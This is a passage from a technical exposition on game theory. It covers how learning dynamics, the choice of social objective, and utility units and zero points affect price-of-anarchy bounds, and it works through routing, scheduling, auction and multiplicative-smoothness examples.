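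After a day on which nearly everyone used the same road, drivers divide their odds of choosing it again by $e^a$, which is about 55 at the threshold for $p=1$. Drivers who react less strongly, or who do not all adjust on the same day, may well avoid the instability. But differences between drivers do not reliably prevent it, since Bielawski and several of the same co-authors found in 2025 that chaos also occurs in populations whose members learn at different rates.

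### Chaos with vanishing swap regret

In the road examples, large swings require large regret. In games with finitely many players, play can be chaotic even when average swap regret vanishes, which is a stricter condition than vanishing external regret. In symbols, player $i$'s swap regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_i(s^t) - \min_{\rho}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_i\bigl(\rho(s_i^t),\,s_{-i}^t\bigr),$$

where the minimum is over all rules $\rho$ for replacing strategies, including rules that leave some of them unchanged.

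Theorem 11 of *Paradoxes* describes games with six players, who each have two strategies and whose payoffs are sums over pairs of players. When the players follow replicator dynamics from certain starting points, their play is chaotic forever, but their average swap regret falls at a rate of $1/T$ and their average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium.

The regret bound holds in any game with two strategies per player. Under replicator dynamics, a player's total regret against a fixed strategy never exceeds $\ln(1/q)$, where $q$ is the initial probability of that strategy. If both strategies start at 1/2, this is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, however long play lasts. Besides changing nothing, the player has three swap rules: always use the first strategy, always use the second, or exchange them. The regret for exchanging them is the sum of the other two regrets, so swap regret is at most $2\ln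 2$.

The chaos comes from a system of three populations that Peixe and Rodrigues studied in 2022. Members of the same population also interact with one another, which an ordinary game between individual players does not allow. *Paradoxes* therefore gives each population a copy and lets the originals interact only with the copies. If each original and its copy start with the same probabilities, their probabilities stay equal and follow the chaotic path of the three-population system.

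If such a game is smooth, the repeated-play theorem still bounds the players' average cost. We can use the bound to estimate how well the group does over time, but not to predict what any player will do far in the future.

The starting points at which the copies match the originals have zero volume, so a typical start would not produce permanent chaos. *Paradoxes* simulated ten paths in which the originals and copies initially differed by about 0.00001. The paths followed the chaotic one for a while and then left it. Four players each settled on a single strategy, while the other two kept cycling. The initial differences determined which cycle they reached.

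## What the system is supposed to optimise

We can't compute a price of anarchy until someone chooses a social objective, even if we know exactly which outcome the players will reach. In a game with only one possible long-run outcome, the price of anarchy can still depend heavily on that choice.

### One outcome, three ratios

One player chooses a row and the other a column. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

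| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 9, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The column player does better with right whatever the row player does, and a row player who expects right prefers bottom. Bottom-right is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. It is also the only coarse correlated equilibrium. To prove this, let $p_{TL}$, $p_{TR}$, $p_{BL}$ and $p_{BR}$ be the probabilities of the four outcomes. Committing to right would raise the column player's expected payoff by

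$$2p_{TL} + p_{BL},$$

and in equilibrium this gain cannot be positive, so both probabilities are zero. The column player then always plays right. Committing to bottom would raise the row player's expected payoff by $p_{TR}$, so that probability is zero too.

No-regret learners must therefore play bottom-right almost all the time. Suppose each player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, and let the same symbols stand for shares of rounds. Then $2p_{TL} + p_{BL} \le \varepsilon$ for the column player and $p_{TR} - 8p_{TL} \le \varepsilon$ for the row player. Together, these inequalities imply that the share of rounds in which the players are away from bottom-right is at most $5.5\varepsilon$, or 5.5 per cent if $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

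Only the objective is still open. Here are the scores of each outcome under three common choices:

| Social objective | Top-left | Top-right | Bottom-left | Bottom-right | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| Lowest payoff | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Product of payoffs | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 9/4 = 2.25 |

The product is on a different scale from the other two, since doubling both payoffs multiplies it by four. Its square root, the geometric mean, is 3 at top-left and 2 at bottom-right, which gives a ratio of 3/2.

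Suppose two planners agree about the rules of the game and how people will play it. A planner who maximises the sum of payoffs would conclude that self-interest loses the players 60 per cent of the achievable welfare. One who looks at the lowest payoff would find nothing to improve, and would regard a move to top-left as halving welfare.

### What each objective counts as a loss

When the objective is the sum of the players' payoffs, a loss is any fall in the total, whoever bears it. Moving from bottom-right to top-left lowers the column player's payoff by 1 and raises the row player's by 7, so the total rises by 6. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou suggested the sum of all delays as a natural objective for a network, but used a different one in their model.

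The sum is easiest to defend as an objective when payoffs are in money and winners can compensate losers. If the row player promises to pay 2.5 whenever the column player chooses left, left becomes the column player's better choice in either row. The players then reach top-left with 6.5 and 3.5, and both prefer this to bottom-right. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi offered another defence that doesn't require such payments. Someone who had an equal chance of being either player would compare average payoffs, here 5 and 2, and choose top-left.

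If the objective is the lowest payoff, one outcome is worse than another only if its worst-off player gets less. Top-left and bottom-left therefore both score 1, although the row player gets 8 more at top-left and the column player gets the same in both. The best-known defence of priority for the worst-off is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), although Rawls applied it to the main institutions of a society and to basic goods such as income and opportunities, not to payoffs in individual games.

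Nash welfare is the product of the players' payoffs, so proportional changes matter. Moving from bottom-right to top-left multiplies the row player's payoff by 4.5 and the column player's by 1/2, so the product rises by a factor of 2.25. John Nash proposed maximising the product in 1950 as the solution to a bargaining problem, with each person's gain measured from what they would get if the talks failed. Papers that advocate it for the price of anarchy, including *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, do so because it does not require a common unit of utility.

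These three objectives belong to a single family, the power means. For $n$ players with positive payoffs $u_i$,

$$M_p(u) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p=1$ this is the average, which gives the same ratios as the sum. As $p$ approaches 0 it tends to the geometric mean, and as $p$ falls towards $-\infty$ it tends to the lowest payoff. Economists often call $1-p$ the degree of inequality aversion. At bottom-right every power mean is 2, because the payoffs are equal, so the ratio depends on the score of top-left:

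| $p$ | Score of top-left | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| −1/2 | 2.25 | 1.125 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 1 |

Below about $p=-0.74$, bottom-right is itself the optimum, so someone who wants to give extra weight to the worse-off player still has to decide how much.

For costs, the corresponding family is the $\ell_k$ norms, $\bigl(\sum_i C_i^k\bigr)^{1/k}$ with $k \ge 1$. The norm is the sum at $k=1$ and tends to the highest cost as $k$ grows. Cohen, Dürr and Nguyen defend intermediate values of $k$ for computer systems in *Smooth Inequalities and Equilibrium Inefficiency in Scheduling Games*. They associate a low total completion time with good service overall and a low maximum with fairness, and report that operators avoid schedules that optimise only one of the two.

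Suppose three jobs finish at times 1, 1 and 4 under one schedule and at 1, 3 and 3 under another. The first schedule has the lower total (6 against 7) and the lower sum of squares (18 against 19). But it has the higher sum of cubes (66 against 55), so the schedule that minimises the sum of $k$-th powers changes between $k=2$ and $k=3$.

### Pareto efficiency

Requiring only Pareto efficiency is one way to avoid weighing one player's gain against another's. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. In the four-outcome game, this rules out bottom-left. The other three outcomes, top-left, top-right and bottom-right, are all efficient, so the criterion cannot rank them.

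It can be just as uninformative in games with many players. Suppose each job chooses one of $m$ identical machines, and its cost is the machine's load, the total size of the jobs there. If job $j$ has size $w_j$, the ratios $w_j/C_j$ of the jobs on any one machine add up to 1. Hence

$$\sum_j \frac{w_j}{C_j} = \text{number of machines in use}.$$

A change that helped one job and hurt none would raise the left-hand side, so it would have to use more machines. Every assignment that uses all the machines is therefore Pareto efficient. With 100 equal jobs and two machines, this includes putting 99 jobs on one machine and one on the other.

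Therefore, every pure equilibrium on identical machines is Pareto efficient. If a machine is idle in equilibrium, each job must have a machine to itself, because a job that shared one would move to the idle machine. No job can do better than having its own machine.

*Pareto efficiency and approximate pareto efficiency in routing and load balancing games* (Aumann and Dombb, 2010) identifies settings in which equilibria are always Pareto efficient. For other settings, it defines a measure of the distance from Pareto efficiency and gives upper and lower bounds on it.

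A simple measure of this kind is the largest factor $\alpha$ by which some other outcome would divide every player's cost at once. If every cost falls by a factor of at least $\alpha$, so does the sum, and $\alpha$ therefore never exceeds the price of anarchy for the sum. The two are equal in the three-player game that attains 5/2, where each player has cost 5 at the bad equilibrium and 2 at the optimum. They are also equal in the two-link cost-sharing game, where all $k$ players could cut their payments by a factor of almost $k$. In Pigou's example, $\alpha$ is 1, because some drivers have a travel time of 1 in every outcome.

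The case for intervening depends entirely on how we weigh different people when $\alpha$ is 1 and the sum-based ratio is large, but not when $\alpha$ is large.

### One scheduling game, several objectives

The game with identical machines shows how much the choice of objective can change the published bounds. Chen, Epstein and colleagues point out in *Maximizing the Minimum Load* that the equilibria are the same whatever the social objective, because jobs respond only to their own costs. They compare the makespan (the highest load) and the lowest load as objectives. Maximising the lowest load makes sense if the loads are benefits to be shared fairly.

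In one example, three machines receive jobs of sizes 13, 9, 9, 6, 6 and 6. Putting the two 9s together, the three 6s together and the 13 alone gives the lowest possible makespan, 18, and a lowest load of 13. Pairing each 6 with one of the larger jobs gives loads of 19, 15 and 15, which raises the lowest load to 15, the highest possible, but increases the makespan to 19. Both arrangements are equilibria, so a planner choosing between them would need to know whether the objective is to minimise the makespan or maximise the lowest load.

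For the makespan, the worst ratio over pure equilibria is $2m/(m+1)$, as mentioned earlier, and the upper bound has a short proof. Let $L$ be the makespan of an equilibrium. If the busiest machine has only one job, no assignment can do better. Otherwise the smallest job there has size at most $L/2$. That job does not want to move, so every other machine has a load of at least $L/2$. The total load is at least $L + (m-1)L/2$, and the optimal makespan is at least the average load, so

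$$\text{optimal makespan} \ge \frac{(m+1)L}{2m}.$$

Mansour, Adiv and colleagues (2006), in *Computational Learning Theory*, give examples in which the ratio of the makespan to the optimum approaches 2 as the number of machines $m$ grows. Two jobs of size 1 share a machine, while tiny jobs fill each of the other machines to a load of 1. Neither large job gains by moving, and the makespan is 2. Separating the large jobs and spreading out the tiny ones reduces the makespan to about $1+1/m$.

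Mixed equilibria are worse. If $m$ jobs of size 1 each choose among $m$ machines uniformly at random, the expected makespan grows like $\log m/\log\log m$, while the optimum is 1. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou gave this example in 1999, but their upper bound was much higher, of order $\sqrt{m\log m}$. Two groups later showed that the example is the worst case up to a constant factor. For machines of different speeds, Czumaj and Vöcking found a slightly faster rate, $\log m/\log\log\log m$ (*Tight bounds for worst-case equilibria*, 2002).

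The growth is slow, and with 1,000 machines the expected makespan in this example is about 5.5. But the ratio for the sum of costs stays at the $2-1/m$ found earlier, because a job's expected cost does not depend on how the rest of the load is spread across the other machines.

With the lowest load as the objective, the same random play looks disastrous. The optimum is 1, but the lowest load is zero unless every machine happens to receive exactly one job, which has probability $m!/m^m$. For ten jobs on ten machines, the three objectives give these ratios:

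| Objective | Value at the optimum | Expected value under random play | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per job | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Makespan | 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Lowest load | 1 | 0.00036 | about 2,756 |

Chen and colleagues proved that the mixed price of anarchy for the lowest load grows exponentially with the number of machines $m$. For pure equilibria, they found that the worst ratio over all numbers of machines is exactly 1.7, lower than the limit of 2 for the makespan. So whether selfish play looks worse under the lowest load or the makespan depends on whether the players randomise. If the objective is the ratio of the highest load to the lowest, the pure price of anarchy is 2 for any $m \geq 2$.

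### Low regret and the busiest link

Blum and colleagues asked whether the makespan bounds extend to no-regret players. The bounds extend for two identical links, where the ratio is 3/2 for both mixed equilibria and no-regret play, but not for $n$ links, where the ratio for no-regret play is at least of order $\sqrt n$, much higher than for mixed equilibria.

Their example has $n$ jobs of size 1, divided into $2\sqrt n$ groups of $\sqrt n/2$ jobs. The groups take turns crowding onto link 1, while every other job has a link to itself. The jobs outside the crowd rotate over the other links. With $n=100$, there are 20 groups of 5 jobs. Each job spends one round in 20 on a link with load 5 and the rest alone, so its average cost is

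$$\tfrac{1}{20}\times 5 + \tfrac{19}{20}\times 1 = 1.2.$$

A job that stayed on any other link would usually share it with another job, and the average load there would be about 1.95. If the job stayed on link 1, the average load would be about 5.95. No job has positive regret, yet the makespan is 5 in every round, against an optimum of 1. With 10,000 links the makespan would be 50, while uniform random play would give an expected makespan of about 6.7.

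The players' costs are close to optimal throughout. The ratio is high because we record the load on the busiest link in each round before averaging. If we instead average each job's cost over time and then take the highest, the ratio for 100 links is 1.2. Blum and colleagues show that the price of total anarchy for this second objective is at most 2. If we scale the sizes so that the optimal makespan is 1, then no job is larger than 1 and the total size is at most $n$, so some link has an average load of at most 1. A job that always used that link would have an average cost of at most 2, and a no-regret job does almost as well or better.

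Both objectives are about the worst-off. The makespan in each round matters if the system has to wait for its slowest link, whereas the long-run average matters if the same users return every day and can take turns being delayed.

With the sum of costs, the result is better still when there are many jobs. Suppose $k$ jobs of size 1 use $n$ identical links, with loads $x_e$ in a given round and $x^*_e$ at the optimum. Switching each job to its optimal link would give a total cost of at most

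$$\sum_e x^*_e(x_e+1) \le \tfrac12\sum_e x_e^2 + \tfrac12\sum_e (x^*_e)^2 + k .$$

For no-regret players, this also bounds the total cost averaged over the rounds, in the limit. Rearranging shows that this average exceeds the optimum by at most $2k$. The optimum is at least $k^2/n$, so the ratio of the average to the optimum is at most $1 + 2n/k$, which is 1.02 for 1,000 jobs on 10 links. Blum and colleagues prove a similar result for links whose speeds do not differ too much.

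Low regret can also protect the worst-off player. In the game where $k$ sellers choose where to set up stalls, total sales always equal the number of customers, $N$, so they cannot be used to measure inefficiency. Blum and colleagues instead take the lowest sales of any seller as the objective, which has an optimum of $N/k$. If one seller left, the other $k-1$ would share all $N$ customers, so at least one of them would get $N/(k-1)$ or more. The first seller can copy that seller's location and take half of these sales. In equilibrium each seller therefore gets at least $N/(2k-2)$, and the price of anarchy is $(2k-2)/k$.

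Blum and colleagues proved that any no-regret seller averages at least this much in the limit, however the others behave. The guarantee does not cover individual days. In the earlier example with three sellers who rotate, each day one of them sells to only one customer.

### Why smoothness suits the sum

A smoothness proof bounds the sum of the players' costs, so it bounds the social cost only if the social cost is no larger than that sum.

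Without the condition on the sum, the smoothness inequality can give a false bound, as an example with one player shows. The player chooses between A and B, each of which costs the player 1. B also imposes a cost of 100 on a bystander, which the planner includes in the social cost. Choosing B is an equilibrium with a social cost of 101, while the optimum is 1. Yet the smoothness inequality holds with $\lambda=1$ and $\mu=0$, because the player's own cost is always 1 and the social cost is never below 1. We would therefore wrongly conclude that the price of anarchy is 1.

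The makespan satisfies the condition, since the highest cost never exceeds the sum, but smoothness gives a useless bound for it. Suppose $n$ jobs of size 1 occupy $n$ different machines in both $s$ and $s^*$, and each job's machine in $s^*$ differs from its machine in $s$. A job that switches alone joins another job and has cost 2, so the hypothetical costs add up to $2n$. Since the makespan is 1 in both outcomes, the smoothness inequality requires $\lambda + \mu \ge 2n$. The resulting bound is at least $2n$, although the pure price of anarchy is below 2.

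Cohen and colleagues found a way to use smoothness for the $\ell_k$ norms. In their game each machine runs its jobs one at a time, shortest first, and a job's cost is the time at which it finishes. They replace each cost by its $k$-th power. Since a lower cost always has a lower $k$-th power, the pure equilibria are unchanged, and the new social cost is a sum. They then prove that

$$\sum_j C_j(s^*_j, s_{-j})^k \le \lambda \sum_j C_j(s^*)^k + \mu \sum_j C_j(s)^k,$$

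with $\mu = (k+1)/(k+2)$ and $\lambda$ of order $\alpha^k(k+1)^k$ for some constant $\alpha$. This bounds the ratio of the sums of $k$-th powers by $\lambda/(1-\mu) = (k+2)\lambda$. Taking the $k$-th root gives a price of anarchy of order $k^{(k+1)/k}$ for the norm itself.

For large $k$ this is roughly proportional to $k$, so the guarantee weakens as the objective gives more weight to the slowest jobs. Among deterministic scheduling rules that run each job without interruption, leave no idle time, and use only the jobs' running times on their own machine, no other rule improves on it by more than a constant factor. For the makespan, Cohen and colleagues designed a rule with a ratio of order $\log m$, but it also needs the jobs' running times on other machines.

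When outcomes are random, replacing costs with their $k$-th powers can change which option a player prefers. A cost of 0 or 3.8 with equal probability has a mean of 1.9, which is below a guaranteed cost of 2, but its mean square is 7.22, which is above 2² = 4. Players with low regret in completion times may therefore have high regret in squared completion times. The smoothness bound covers learning players only if they minimise the $k$-th powers of their costs, which amounts to assuming that they dislike risk.

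### Whose welfare counts

Defining the objective also requires deciding whose costs and payoffs to count. In the auction results in earlier sections, welfare is the value of the goods to the winners, without subtracting what they pay. This includes the seller's payoff as well as the bidders', because each payment lowers a bidder's payoff and raises the seller's by the same amount.

Suppose two bidders each value a single good at 1, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If both bid 1, the winner pays 1 and the seller gets the entire gain. If one bids 1 and the other bids 0, the winner pays nothing and keeps the entire gain. Both outcomes are equilibria in which nobody bids more than the good is worth to them. Total welfare, including the seller's, is 1 in both, which is optimal. If the objective counts only the bidders' welfare, the price of anarchy is infinite because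 the first equilibrium gives them zero. If the objective is revenue, the price of anarchy is also infinite because the second equilibrium raises none.

The bound of 2 for auctions therefore does not guarantee the bidders half of anything, because they may keep very little of the goods' value after paying.

Tolls raise the same issue. In Pigou's example, a toll worth 1/2 on the narrow road lowers the average travel time from 1 to 3/4. But drivers on the narrow road spend 1/2 in time and pay 1/2 in tolls, and drivers on the wide road spend 1 in time. Everyone bears a total cost of 1, just as before the toll. The saving of 1/4 equals the toll revenue (half the drivers paying 1/2 each), so drivers benefit only if someone spends that revenue on them.

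Some objectives leave out people whom the game affects. In the market-stall game, an equal division of sales is optimal, and the sellers can achieve it by all setting up in the same place. Customers who live far away would have a long walk, but the objective does not include their walking time.

### What each player could guarantee alone

We can judge an outcome against each player's safety level instead of against a social optimum. A player's safety level is the lowest expected cost they can guarantee even if all the others coordinate against them. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* proposes this as a minimum standard, and its Theorem 5 shows that an outcome can meet the usual welfare bound while every player does worse than their safety level.

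Suppose $N$ players, with $N$ even, choose between two identical links whose cost equals their load. The optimum splits them equally, for a total cost of $N^2/2$. If everyone crowds onto one link, the total is $N^2$, twice the optimum and within the bound of 5/2. Each player pays $N$. By choosing a link at random, a player could have guaranteed an expected cost of

$$1 + \frac{N-1}{2} = \frac{N+1}{2}.$$

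The other $N-1$ players cannot change this, since the player is equally likely to meet each of them wherever those others go. With 10 players, each has a cost of 10 but could have guaranteed an expected cost of 5.5.

The gap widens with steeper costs. If a link with load $x$ costs $x^d$, each player in the crowd incurs a cost of $N^d$ but could have guaranteed $(N^d+1)/2$. The total cost is $2^d$ times the optimum, which is still within the smoothness bound for costs of degree $d$. For $d=2$, the ratio is 4 and the bound is about 9.6.

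This is a warning about reading "within 5/2 of the optimum" as "acceptable", and not a prediction about no-regret players. The crowded outcome is not an equilibrium, since any player could move to the empty link and pay 1. Nor can no-regret players fall short of their safety levels in the long run. The best fixed strategy in hindsight costs at most as much as the average over fixed strategies, however we weight them. If we weight them by the player's safest mixed strategy, that average is at most the safety level $v_i$. Hence

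$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T C_i(s^t) \le v_i + \frac{R_i(T)}{T}.$$

There is no such guarantee for players whose regret does not vanish. For example, the drivers who switch together each day between two identical roads do worse than if each had chosen a road at random.

Theorem 6 of *Paradoxes* shows that some equilibria only just meet the standard. It concerns games in which players choose among identical resources with costs $x^d$. In the equilibrium where everyone randomises uniformly, each player's expected cost is exactly what they could guarantee against opponents who randomise independently to hurt them. With four players and six resources, that cost is 3/2, compared with 1 in the pure equilibria.

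For payoffs, a player's safety level is the highest expected payoff they can guarantee. In the four-outcome game, the column player can guarantee 2 by choosing right, and the row player can guarantee 17/9 (about 1.89) by choosing top with probability 1/9. Bottom-right is the only outcome that gives both players at least these amounts. Top-left maximises the sum of payoffs but gives the column player only 1, so without compensation that player would do better to refuse the planner's choice.

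## Units, zero points and comparing one person's utility with another's

Even after a planner has chosen a social objective, the price of anarchy can depend on the units of each player's utility, although the players' behaviour does not. If we multiply one player's payoffs by a positive number, or add a constant to them, that player ranks the options as before, so all four kinds of equilibrium stay the same. Multiplying the payoffs multiplies the player's regret by the same number, and adding a constant leaves it unchanged, so no-regret play is still no-regret.

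Suppose we divide the row player's payoffs by 10 in the four-outcome game of the previous section. Bottom-right is still the only equilibrium, but the scores change:

| Social objective | Top-left | Top-right | Bottom-left | Bottom-right | Old ratio | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs | 1.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.41 |
| Lowest payoff | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 4.5 |
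| Product of payoffs | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The sum is now largest at top-right instead of top-left. Other units for the row player could give the sum's ratio any value from 1.3 up to almost 4.5. The ratio of products stays the same because both products contain the factor of 1/10, which cancels.

If the payoffs are sums of money, dividing only one player's payoffs by 10 is a mistake. But utilities often only describe preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that someone with consistent preferences among lotteries acts as if maximising an expected utility, and that these preferences do not determine the utility's unit or zero point. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* argues from this that a measure of efficiency should not depend on either.

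Rescaling one player's payoffs can still change how play develops. With a fixed learning rate, multiplicative weights reacts more strongly to larger payoffs. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* points out that multiplying every player's payoffs by the same factor only changes the speed of replicator dynamics, whereas using different factors can change the path. In the earlier game with costs of 1, 2 and 3, about 74 per cent of starting points lead to the good equilibrium. If we multiply player 2's costs by a very large factor, player 2 adapts almost at once, so only player 1's starting point matters and the share falls towards 2/3.

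### Adding a constant

Ratios of costs also depend on the zero point. In the general version of that game, the three costs are 1, $w$ and $w+1$, and the worst pure equilibrium costs $w$ times the optimum. If we add a constant $K$ to every cost, the players face the same choices as before, but the ratio becomes

$$\frac{w+K}{1+K}.$$

For $w=100$, the ratio is 100 when $K=0$ and 1.99 when $K=99$. In both cases, each player gets 99 less at the worse equilibrium than at the better one.

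*Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a traffic version of this problem. Suppose that the drivers in Pigou's example must first use an access road that takes time $b$. The price of anarchy falls from 4/3 to $(1+b)/(3/4+b)$, which is about 1.14 for $b=1$ and 1.03 for $b=9$. The drivers still waste an average of 1/4 of a unit of time at the fork. Shilov and colleagues argue that the measured inefficiency of the fork should not depend on how far away the drivers started.

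Someone who wants to know the share of their whole journey that drivers could save may reasonably include the access road. Unlike the ratio, the difference in total cost does not depend on the zero point, but it requires a common unit.

### Negative intercepts and the bound of 5/2

The bound of 5/2 does not cover the game with costs 1, $w$ and $w+1$, because some of its resources have negative intercepts. *Paradoxes* builds the game from four resources, one for each outcome. A player who chooses A or B uses the two resources for the outcomes that this choice leaves possible, so the players share only the resource for the outcome that occurs. A player who uses a resource alone pays $\delta < 1/2$ for it. If both players use it, each pays the intended cost of that outcome minus $\delta$. Each player's total cost is therefore exactly the intended cost.

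Every resource has a positive cost that rises with load, but a straight line through its costs at one and two users can have a negative intercept. For $w=100$ and $\delta=0.4$, the resource for both players choosing B costs 0.4 with one user and 99.6 with two, so the intercept is $-98.8$.

Adding 100 to the cost of each resource makes all the intercepts positive and brings this game within the bound. Each player uses two resources in every outcome, so each player's cost always rises by 200. This leaves incentives unchanged but lowers the ratio from 100 to $300/201$, or about 1.49.

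The restriction is usually defended on the grounds that an empty resource cannot have a negative delay, but *Paradoxes* objects that nobody experiences that delay. If a machine takes one second for the first task and two for each later one, because it has to cool down in between, its cost for $x$ tasks is $2x-1$, which is positive whenever the machine is in use. Costs estimated from data can also have negative coefficients, and the restriction would require all $d+1$ coefficients of a degree-$d$ polynomial to be nonnegative.

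The restriction limits how steeply costs rise. For a cost $ax+b$, the intercept is nonnegative exactly when doubling the load never more than doubles the cost. The cooling machine breaks this rule, since its cost triples from one user to two, but it still has a finite bound. For costs of $2x-1$, the method that gave 5/3 and 1/3 gives $\lambda=13/5$ and $\mu=2/5$, and hence a bound of 13/3. The three-player game attains this bound if every resource costs $2x-1$ and we duplicate the $h$ resources. Each player's cost is then 13 in the bad equilibrium, would still be 13 after switching, and is 3 in the optimum.

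The ratio becomes unbounded only when a class allows a second user to multiply the cost by an arbitrarily large factor. In another example from *Paradoxes*, two players choose between two identical resources that cost $\varepsilon^2$ alone and $\varepsilon$ when shared. If both randomise equally, the ratio is $(1+\varepsilon)/(2\varepsilon)$, or 50.5 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The ratio is large because sharing multiplies the cost by $1/\varepsilon$, whatever the unit of cost. The paper stresses that the slopes can be arbitrarily small, but slopes depend on that unit.

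Excluding negative intercepts is therefore a reasonable way to limit steepness, but costs with negative intercepts are possible. An analyst who measures such costs can compute a separate bound for them, as with the cooling machine.

### What different comparisons allow

We could try to remove arbitrary units by rescaling each player's utility to run from 0 to 1. In the four-outcome game, the sum of the rescaled utilities would give a ratio of 1.6, whatever units we started with. But the ranking of two outcomes would then depend on each player's best and worst available outcomes. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two people whose costs are $(2,4)$ under $x$, $(4,2)$ under $y$ and $(3,3)$ under $z$. If we divide each person's costs by their range and add the results, $x$ and $y$ tie. If the costs under $z$ change to $(1,8)$, $x$ has a lower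 total than $y$ (4/3 against 5/3) and so ranks higher, although the costs under $x$ and $y$ haven't changed.

Social choice theory rules this out with independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition under which the ranking of two outcomes may depend only on people's utilities in those two outcomes. Hall and her co-authors add two conditions: an outcome that is better for everyone must rank higher, and small errors in the utilities must not overturn a strict ranking. If there are at least three outcomes, any complete and consistent ranking that meets all three conditions comes from a single function of the individual utilities.

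The form of that function depends on which comparisons between people are meaningful. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, summarise results by Amartya Sen, Kevin Roberts and others. Each row of the table gives the changes to the utilities that must leave the ranking of outcomes as it was:

| Permitted changes | Meaningful comparisons between people | Objectives left |
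|---|---|---|
| Any increasing transformation, the same for everyone | Who is better off | The lowest utility, given a mild equity condition |
| One common unit and one common zero point | Levels and gains | The average plus a term that depends on inequality |
| One common unit, separate zero points | Gains and losses | A weighted sum |
| Separate units and zero points | None | The weighted product of gains, if there is a fixed baseline |

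This concerns rankings, but ratios require more. If each person's zero point is chosen separately, the sum of utilities still ranks outcomes consistently, but the ratio between two outcomes' sums can take many values, as adding $K$ showed.

In the last row, without a baseline, independence leaves only the information about which of two outcomes each person prefers. If someone's utilities in the two outcomes are 9 and 2, we can turn them into any other two numbers in the same order by changing the unit and the zero point. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem then applies, and Shilov, Elokda and their co-authors conclude that no rule meets the conditions. Strictly, one kind of rule does meet them, by following one fixed person's preferences and ignoring everyone else's.

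Roberts avoided the problem in a 1980 paper by letting the ranking also depend on utilities in one fixed baseline outcome. Each person's gain over the baseline doesn't depend on their zero point, and changing their unit multiplies all their gains by the same factor.

A small example shows why this leads to a product. Suppose gains of $(1,4)$ rank above gains of $(2,2)$. Doubling person 1's numbers and halving person 2's must not affect the ranking, so $(2,2)$ ranks above $(4,1)$. Then $(1,4)$ ranks above $(4,1)$, which contradicts equal treatment, because the two pairs differ only in who gets which gain. Ranking $(2,2)$ above $(1,4)$ leads to the same contradiction. The pairs must therefore tie, and both have a product of 4. The same argument works for any two pairs with equal products. Without equal treatment, the gains can have different exponents in the product.

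This argument still involves trade-offs between people. Equal exponents mean that doubling one person's gain makes up for halving another's. Even if the row player in the four-outcome game regards the doubling as trivial and the column player regards the halving as a disaster, the product is unchanged.

The argument cannot rest on behaviour alone either, although *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* describes its ratio as depending only on the game's strategic structure. If we add 8 to the row player's payoff in the four-outcome game whenever the column player chooses right, and 2 to the column player's payoff whenever the row player chooses bottom, every incentive stays the same because neither player can affect their own bonus. But bottom-right now gives 10 and 4, the highest payoff for both players, and the price of anarchy is 1 under any sensible objective, including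 the product. The bonuses change how much the players like each outcome, which nobody could infer from how they play this game.

### Smoothness for products

A smoothness inequality for sums can fail when one player's unit changes, so products need a version of their own. Let $g_i(s)>0$ be player $i$'s gain over the baseline, and let the weights $p_i$ be positive and add up to 1. Nash welfare is then

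$$W(s) = \prod_i g_i(s)^{p_i}.$$

*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* calls a game multiplicatively smooth if there are numbers $\Lambda \ge 1$ and $0 < \theta \le 1$ (the paper writes $\lambda$ for $\theta$) such that every pair of outcomes satisfies

$$\prod_i g_i(s^*_i, s_{-i})^{p_i} \ge \frac{1}{\Lambda}\, W(s^*)^{\theta}\, W(s)^{1-\theta}.$$

On the left, as before, each player switches alone to their strategy in $s^*$. The exponents on the right add up to 1, so changing one player's unit multiplies both sides by the same factor.

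At a pure equilibrium $s$, no player gains by switching, so $W(s)$ is at least the left-hand side. Hence

$$W(s) \ge \frac{1}{\Lambda}\, W(s^*)^{\theta}\, W(s)^{1-\theta}.$$

Dividing by $W(s)^{1-\theta}$ and taking the power $1/\theta$ shows that $W(s^*)/W(s)$ is at most $\Lambda^{1/\theta}$.

For coarse correlated equilibria, the paper proves a bound when $\theta=1$. Let $\bar g_i$ be player $i$'s expected gain. Then

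$$\begin{aligned} \prod_i \bar g_i^{\,p_i} &\ge \prod_i \mathbb{E}\bigl[g_i(s^*_i,s_{-i})\bigr]^{p_i} \\ &\ge \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\prod_i g_i(s^*_i,s_{-i})^{p_i}\Bigr] \ge \frac{W(s^*)}{\Lambda}. \end{aligned}$$

The first step uses the equilibrium condition, the second uses Hölder's inequality, and the third applies smoothness to every outcome. If $\theta$ were below 1, the last expression would contain the average of $W(s)^{1-\theta}$. The proof would need a lower bound on that average in terms of the expected gains, but Hölder's inequality gives only an upper bound.

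The same steps cover learning players. If player $i$'s average regret is at most $r_i \ge 0$, then

$$\prod_i (\bar g_i + r_i)^{p_i} \ge \frac{W(s^*)}{\Lambda},$$

where $\bar g_i$ is now the average gain over the rounds. As regret vanishes, the Nash welfare of the players' average gains is at least $1/\Lambda$ of the optimum.

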